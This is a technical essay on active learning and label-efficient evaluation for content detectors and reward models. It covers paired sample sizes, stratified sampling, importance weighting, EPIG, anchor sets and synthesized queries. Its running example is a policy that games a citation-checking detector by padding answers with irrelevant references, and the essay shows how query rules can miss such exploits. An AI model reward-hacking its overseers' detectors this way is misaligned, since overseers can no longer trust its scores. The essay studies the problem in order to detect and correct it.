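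$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)-2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the detectors' misses. The 5% level and 80% power give $z$ values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. With $\rho=0$, $\sigma^2$ is $0.09+0.16=0.25$, and $N$ is $7.85\times0.25/0.01$, or about 196 hateful posts. If the team uses a separate sample for each detector, it needs about 196 hateful posts in each sample. Finding 196 hateful posts by random sampling takes about 19,600 labels.

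Testing both detectors on the same posts halves the total number of posts needed, even when their misses are unrelated. It saves more posts if the detectors tend to miss the same ones, as two versions of one detector usually will.

| Design | Hateful posts needed | Random posts to label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 196 per detector | 39,200 in total |
| Same sample, $\rho=0$ | 196 | 19,600 |
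| Same sample, $\rho=0.3$ | 140 | 14,000 |
| Same sample, $\rho=0.67$ | 71 | 7,100 |

The last row is the best possible case, in which the new detector misses every post the old one missed and some others. The formula is only approximate with so few misses, so a team should allow for somewhat more. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models, Kotawala found that the paired formula required fewer items than an unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15.

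Kotawala also warns against calculating the sample size for a paired test by multiplying a calculator's figure by $1-\rho$. Several common calculators report the size per group for an unpaired test, so the result is roughly half the number needed. In the hate-speech case with $\rho=0$, this shortcut would give about 97 posts instead of 196. A team may also need more labels if the posts come in clusters, such as many posts from one author, because posts in a cluster tend to share errors.

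Stratifying can further reduce the number of labels needed. The team sorts the posts into bands by detector score, labels a random sample from each band, and weights each band's results by its size. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this for estimating *recall*, the share of violating comments that a platform catches. A poor classifier makes the bands less useful but cannot bias the estimate, because people decide the labels. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands, instead of 600 at random, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

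Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also favor likely errors within each band. Their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z(x_{jk})\,\frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})} .$$

Band $j$ contains a fraction $w_j$ of the pool and receives $n_j$ labels, and $z$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The ratio is a case's chance of selection under random sampling, $p_j$, divided by its actual chance, $q_j$, so cases that the method selects more often than random sampling would count for less. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. The gain depends on how well the scores predict errors. On another digit dataset, the method did worse than the same weighting without bands.

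The estimate is unbiased only if every possible error could be sampled, so labels from the query band alone cannot serve as an audit. Confident errors still take many labels to find. If 18,000 posts score near zero and 15 of them are hateful, a random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of containing any.

Detecting a change in misses can take far fewer labels than measuring the miss rate. McNemar's test is the usual one for paired verdicts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that it uses only the cases on which two models disagree. A hateful post that both detectors pass is a miss for both, so it doesn't affect the difference between their miss counts. The team can therefore run both detectors on a large unlabeled archive and have people label only the posts on which the detectors disagree.

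Suppose the detectors disagree on 150 of 20,000 archived posts. Labelers find that the new detector alone misses 25 hateful posts and the old one alone misses 5. McNemar's statistic is $(25-5)^2/(25+5)\approx13.3$, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The team has detected the increase in missed hateful posts with 150 labels instead of thousands. It still has to mix in some clear cases so that the labelers don't see only difficult ones. It also learns nothing about the hateful posts that both detectors miss.

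## Corrections by reweighting, by choosing other queries and by keeping old labels

Uncertainty sampling labels some answers far more often than others. A team that records each answer's chance of selection can undo this imbalance during training by giving more weight to the answers it rarely selects. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built the idea into the selection rule itself. When an answer $x_t$ arrives, their algorithm computes a probability $p_t$ and requests a label with that probability. The labeled answer then gets the weight $1/p_t$. To estimate the loss of a detector $h$ after $T$ answers, the algorithm adds up the weighted losses of the labeled ones and divides by $T$:

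$$\widehat L(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{labeled}}\frac{\ell\bigl(h(x_t),y_t\bigr)}{p_t}.$$

An answer enters this sum with probability $p_t$, and its loss is then weighted by $1/p_t$. On average it therefore contributes its own loss, as it would if the team labeled everything, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed detector.

If $p_t$ never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the detector converges to the best one in its class, even when it is misspecified. In the worst case, though, the guarantee requires $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many examples as ordinary training, or 200 times as many when $p_{\min}=0.1$. Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this by setting $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss on $x_t$ among the detectors that still fit the labels well. The resulting detector is nearly as good as one trained on every label. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential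 Decision Making* (2026) derives newer guarantees for the same kind of weighting, where each query depends on earlier labels.

A hard query band breaks the condition because answers outside it have no chance of selection, and reweighting can't correct for their absence. Suppose the team instead labels everything in the band and a random 2% of the rest. The pool holds 10,000 answers. As in the earlier example, the policy wrote 5% of them, and the band contains 60% of the policy's answers and 2% of the natural ones.

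| Group | Answers in pool | Expected labels | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-made, in band | 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Policy-made, outside band | 200 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Natural, in band | 190 | 190 | 1 | 190 |
| Natural, outside band | 9,310 | 186 | 50 | 9,310 |

Weighting reduces the policy's share of the labeled answers from 45% to 5%, which is its share of the pool. The weights also add noise. Four labels stand for 200 policy-made answers outside the band, some of which may be successful exploits, and an unlucky draw could easily contain two or six instead. A standard formula for the effective number of labels, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 210, so the 680 labels are about as informative as 210 random ones for estimating an average over the whole pool. They still provide a lot of information about the band.

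A single heavily weighted answer can also distort the fit. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) built a dataset with two dense clusters and a ring of outliers around them that had the opposite labels. An outlier with a large weight often distorted a classifier with curved boundaries, which then did worse than with randomly sampled labels. They found this failure hard to trigger on purpose, and linear classifiers were unaffected. They also object more generally that weights restore the right proportions but not the missing detail. In the table, 186 labeled answers still have to represent 9,310. A team that later switches to another type of detector may need the detail that the first detector's queries left out.

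### When removing the bias makes a detector worse

The weight $1/p_t$ suits a stream of answers, but most teams pick from a fixed pool and never label the same answer twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. If the team labels $M$ answers from a pool of $N$, and the $m$th answer had probability $q_m$ of being the next choice, its weight is

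$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

When a team labels 500 examples from a pool of 10,000, the first label gets a weight of about 0.14 if its example was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and about 9.6 if it was a tenth as likely. Every weight is 1 if selection is random or the team labels the entire pool.

These weights also work only if every unlabeled answer has some chance of selection. If the rule can never select certain answers, the estimate leaves out their share of the loss, which matters most when those answers are confident errors. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability and following the usual rule otherwise.

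The weights removed the bias in all of their tests, but this did not always produce a better model. Linear regression improved, but a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits, got slightly worse in both loss and accuracy. Their explanation is that the weights removed only the first of two biases that had been canceling out. Uncertainty sampling picks hard examples, so the average loss on them overstates the loss on the pool. A flexible network also overfits its training examples, so its training loss understates the loss on new ones.

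If that explanation were right, weights should help a network that overfits less. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) tested such a network. Its bias from active selection was larger than its bias from overfitting, but the weights still did not improve its predictions. So the explanation is at best incomplete. For the relabeling loop, the results favor using selection weights with a simple probe, but testing them before relying on them with a fully fine-tuned reward model.

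Farquhar and colleagues add a rule of thumb that applies directly to the loop. Correcting the selection is likely to matter less if the pool does not represent the cases on which the team will use the model, because that mismatch is the larger problem.

### Weighting by source

Selection weights restore the pool, and the policy has already shaped the pool. Restoring natural proportions takes a second weight that depends on who wrote the answer. If the policy share of the pool is $\varepsilon$ and the team wants to train as though it were $\tau$, the combined weight is

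$$w(x) = \frac{1}{p(x)}\times\begin{cases}\tau/\varepsilon & \text{if the policy wrote } x,\\[2pt] (1-\tau)/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } x \text{ is natural.}\end{cases}$$

The team can compute this only if it logs the source of every answer when the answer enters the pool. Inferring the source later from the text is a poor substitute, because a classifier would probably rely on style and attribute answers to the policy when they came from staff who write like it. Answers that the policy drafted and an employee corrected need their own category, since they are neither natural nor purely policy-made. Reweighting doesn't help when the policy wrote the whole pool, because there are no natural answers to upweight.

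In the earlier threshold example, the detector used only a score, and its threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.7 when the policy produced 20% of the pool. Suppose the team reduces the policy's effective share to 5% by weighting each policy-made answer by 0.25 and each natural one by about 1.19. The best threshold returns to 0.5. The detector again passes every supported natural answer, but it also passes every padded one.

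No choice of $\tau$ fixes both errors. A threshold of 0.7 rejects all the padded answers and 40% of the supported natural ones. A threshold of 0.6 passes half the padded answers and rejects 20% of the supported natural ones. The weights only determine how training trades one error against the other, since doubling an answer's weight doubles the penalty for a mistake on it.

The conflict disappears once the detector has the information it needs to recognize padding. With enough labels, any $\tau$ strictly between 0 and 1 then leads to the same rule. Setting $\tau$ to 0 would be a mistake in that case, because it would give no weight to the labels that train the detector to recognize padding. A team that keeps having to adjust source weights every round should probably give the detector more information, such as the text of the cited documents.

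### Weighting toward the current policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the opposite choice of target. They start from a reward model trained on comparisons between answers from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Later in training, it has to score answers from a different policy $\pi$. If it cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for $\pi_0$ usually differs from the best fit for $\pi$, however many labels it has. They leave the old labels as they are and weight each comparison between answers $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$ by

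$$w = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\pi_0(y'\mid x)} .$$

Reweighting requires no new answers or labels. A language model assigns a nonzero probability to every possible answer, so the ratio always exists, but it can be very large. If the current policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 300 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

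In their language-model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 and also limited them in another way. The power alone turns a weight of 300 million into about 1.02, so the pair counts only 2% more than a pair that is equally likely under both policies.

The resulting policies were still better. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries after three stages of training, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, such as from 66.1% to 69.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model replaced human judges in both tasks.

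It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that at each stage it measured distance from the previous stage's policy instead. In a test with one run per method, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Since the weights were also so close to 1, the changed penalty may account for much of the benefit.

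Weighting toward the policy has a good theoretical justification. According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), judging a reward model by the policy it produces amounts to weighting its prediction errors over the starting policy's answers by the same exponential tilt that describes the optimized policy. But weighting toward a policy that pads its answers would raise the threshold in the earlier example to 0.7. Ackermann and colleagues also did not test their reward models on natural examples.

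A compromise is to weight one model toward several sources at once. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on evaluating advertising systems, trains one reward model toward an equal mixture of all the candidate policies, as far as the logged data cover them. For the citation detector, the mixture might include staff, the current policy and a few of its saved versions. A team with good logs could also fit two detectors to the same labels, one weighted toward the policy's answers for use as a reward and one weighted toward natural answers for checking staff work.

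### Choosing queries for a target distribution

Weights apply to labels the team has already collected. A different query rule can avoid requesting labels that reveal little about the answers the team cares about. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), the information-gain measure described earlier, is the mutual information $I(y;\theta\mid x)$. It measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the detector's parameters $\theta$, whether or not that information bears on those answers.

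Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much the label of $x$ is expected to reveal about the label $y_*$ of a random answer $x_*$ from a target distribution $p_*$:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*\sim p_*}\left[\sum_{y,\,y_*} p(y,y_*\mid x,x_*)\,\log\frac{p(y,y_*\mid x,x_*)}{p(y\mid x)\,p(y_*\mid x_*)}\right].$$

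For a committee, the joint probability is the average of $p_k(y\mid x)\,p_k(y_*\mid x_*)$ over the detectors. If knowing $y$ would not change the prediction for $y_*$, the joint probability equals the product in the denominator and the gain is zero.

Suppose four detectors differ in whether they count irrelevant references as support and whether they count a loose paraphrase as support, with one detector for each combination. A padded answer gets 0.95 from the two that count irrelevant references and 0.05 from the others. A paraphrased answer gets 0.8 from the two that count paraphrases and 0.2 from the others. The target consists of staff answers, all of them paraphrases that get these same scores.

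| Candidate for labeling | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| Paraphrased answer | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |

BALD selects the padded answer because its label would settle the larger disagreement. EPIG selects the paraphrase because settling the question of padding would not change any prediction about the staff answers. If views on padding and paraphrase were correlated, the padded answer's label would also be informative about the staff answers, and EPIG would score it higher.

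The experiments support using EPIG on a mixed pool. In one, Bickford Smith and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using a pool that contained all ten digits. EPIG beat BALD by more on this pool than on pools without irrelevant digits. On a synthetic problem with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept choosing extreme points. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) explains that enlarging a pool adds more unusual examples, which BALD tends to select. A policy that keeps trying new strategies could enlarge a pool in the same way.

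The target answers need no labels, so the team could use confidential staff answers that it cannot show to labelers. In the experiments, EPIG also did well when the target sample came from the pool, but doing this in the relabeling loop would put the policy's answers back into the target.

Like other committee methods, EPIG cannot find an error that every detector shares. If the target contains only natural answers, the team also has little reason to label exploits, even though the policy still earns reward from them. Including some of the policy's answers in the target would help with the second problem.

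### Querying only rejected cases

Balcan and Beyhaghi's algorithm avoids manipulated examples by requesting labels only for rejected applicants. Their classifier is a vector $w$ of length 1, and moving one unit costs an applicant $c$.

1. Accept an applicant with reported features $x$ if $w\cdot x\ge 1/c$.
2. Request a label only if the applicant is rejected and $-b\le w\cdot\hat x\le -b/2$, where $\hat x$ is $x$ rescaled to length 1 and $b$ sets the width of the query band.
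3. If the rejected applicant turns out to be qualified, replace $w$ with $w-2(w\cdot\hat x)\hat x$.
4. After a set number of queries, narrow the band and repeat.

(The paper prints a plus sign in the third step, but only the minus sign keeps the length of $w$ at 1, as the proof requires.)

Acceptance is worth 1, so an applicant will move at most $1/c$. Anyone whose true features $z$ satisfy $w\cdot z\ge0$ can reach the higher threshold within that distance, while anyone with $w\cdot z<0$ would have to move farther and so changes nothing. The higher threshold therefore accepts exactly the people a threshold of zero would accept if nobody manipulated their features. Because the band excludes cases very close to the boundary, each correction moves $w$ by a useful amount.

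Each repetition halves the upper bound on the angle between $w$ and the best linear classifier. With $d$ features, the algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the best error rate using about $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ labels, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Reducing the excess error from 1% to 0.01% therefore roughly doubles the number of labels needed. If that number were proportional to $1/\epsilon$, it would grow by a factor of about 100. The guarantee allows inconsistent labels only up to a fraction slightly smaller than $\epsilon$.

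Several of the assumptions fail for a learned policy. A policy's failed attempts land on the rejected side, so that side is no longer free of manipulation. The algorithm also needs the cost $c$ to set its threshold. A policy has no fixed cost per unit of score, because a trick that was hard to produce in one round may be easy in the next.

Of the algorithm's assumptions, symmetry fits the research assistant's answers least well. Under this assumption, applicants' true features are spread evenly in every direction around the origin, so each wrongly accepted applicant has a mirror image who is wrongly rejected, and correcting the wrongful rejections also corrects the wrongful acceptances. A padded answer that passes has no such counterpart among the rejected answers, so a team that labeled only rejections would never label a successful exploit. The algorithm's useful idea is to find examples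 that nobody has manipulated, and a log of sources is a more reliable way to find them than checking which side of the boundary they fall on.

### Quotas and random queries

A quota by source controls what share of the labels goes to the policy's answers. With 1,000 labels per round, a team might spend 400 on random natural answers, 300 on random answers from the current policy and 300 on the query band. At least 400 labels then go to natural answers, however many of the policy's answers are near the boundary.

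Quotas guarantee coverage of each source, but they do not determine how much each source should count in training. If the team filled half the labeled set with the padded answers from the threshold example and trained without weights, the threshold would still move to 0.7. The team also needs source weights, which are less noisy with quotas because every source has enough labels.

Random queries are especially good at finding a policy's successful exploits, because the policy uses them often. In the earlier example of strong optimization, padded and unsupported answers with a score of 0.9 made up 37% of the policy's outputs. A random sample of 20 outputs would contain about seven of them, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10,000. A query band around 0.5 would contain none of these answers. Before optimization, when they made up 0.4% of outputs, finding one took about 250 random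 labels.

Miller, Hu and colleagues tested mixed query rules with a similar purpose, but those rules drew their random queries from the whole pool. With separate quotas, random queries on natural answers guard against drift, and random queries on the current policy's answers find confident errors.

### Writing queries that nobody has produced

Some informative answers may not be in any pool. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate behavior specifically for people to label. Their method searches for a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that maximizes

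$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the behavior under a model of the environment and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. They use four versions of $J$, which favor disagreement among reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward and novelty. The high-reward version looks for confident errors, since a person who sees what the reward model rates most highly can say whether it deserves the rating.

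In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it during testing. In one baseline, the labeled behavior came from a policy that was optimizing the current reward model, much as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. That policy rarely went near the trap, so the reward model never learned about it, and the final agents failed 75% of the time. With synthesized queries, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered one. The reward model also classified fewer bad or neutral states as good.

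Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that ordinary behavior would miss the trap, and simulated users gave perfect labels. The best level of realism for queries also varied between tasks. Unrestricted queries were essential in the trap task, while fully realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game. Real people may not be able to judge unrealistic examples, and Lewis and Gale raised the same objection to artificial text.

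For the citation detector, small edits to real answers would be easier to judge than text written from scratch. The team could add irrelevant references to a good staff answer, or rewrite an unsupported answer without the policy's usual summary and reference list. Labels on these pairs separate padding from style, which labels on the policy's own answers could not do in the earlier example. But the team has to think of the relevant edit, and it may not suspect the feature the detector is using.

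### Keeping an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a set of labeled examples that the team fixes before optimizing the policy and keeps in every round's training data. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to one for a detector that predicts when a robot is about to fail. While reinforcement learning improves the robot's policy, the detector ends attempts that look likely to fail so that new ones can begin. After every training step, the researchers retrain the detector from scratch on up to 400 recent attempts plus a fixed set of 200 that the policy made before reinforcement learning.

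The fixed set supplies failures. As the policy improves, recent attempts become mostly successes, and a detector trained only on those would have too few failures to learn from. The detector probably adds to the shortage, because it cuts short the attempts it expects to fail and only completed attempts enter the recent data. A citation detector could have the reverse problem if nearly all of the policy's borderline answers were unsupported. An anchor set would then supply supported answers.

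With the detector, training reached the standard method's final success rate in 2.9 times fewer simulator steps. Part of the reduction came from restarting the simulator immediately after each success. The experiment covered a single task and did not test retraining without the fixed set, so it does not show how much the old attempts helped. The policy earned reward for completing the task, not for its detector score, and the simulator supplied correct labels, so training did little to push the policy toward the detector's mistakes.

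Huang and colleagues also reset the alarm threshold at every step to just above the 95th percentile of scores for current successes. This is reasonable when the goal is to avoid interrupting a changing policy. But a citation team that set its passing score from the policy's latest answers would redefine "supported" every round, so it should use the anchor set to choose the threshold.

Keeping data from all rounds helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but an anchor set loses influence if the other data keep growing. With 2,000 anchor examples and 500 new labels per round, the anchor examples make up half of the data after four rounds and a quarter after twelve. The team can increase the anchor examples' weight or, like Huang and colleagues, limit how much recent data it keeps. Limiting recent data makes the detector more likely to forget old tricks.

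Anchor labels also preserve the flaws in the original data. In the earlier style example, the old labels kept the credit for references high, so retraining penalized the policy's style instead. A better anchor set would include unsupported answers with many references and supported answers in several styles. People can write both kinds before any policy starts training. The team should keep its audit examples out of the anchor set, because a detector's accuracy on its own training examples is weak evidence about drift.

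### What the corrections cost

| Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Selection weights | Labels outside the query band, and noisier training |
| Source weights | A log of who wrote each answer, and a less accurate fit for whichever source counts less |
| Weights toward the current policy | Each answer's probability under both policies, and probably more errors on natural answers |
| EPIG | About 100 times as much calculation per candidate as BALD with 100 target answers |
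| Querying only rejected cases | No labels on exploits that pass |
| Quotas and random queries | Labels on many easy answers |
| Synthesized queries | A way to generate examples, and time to check that people can judge them |
| Anchor set | Slower adaptation to the policy, and old mistakes that persist until someone relabels them |

The easiest first step is to log each answer's source and chance of selection when the team samples it. This takes almost no effort, and the information may be impossible to recover later. With both logged, the team can change the weights and refit the detector without buying new labels.
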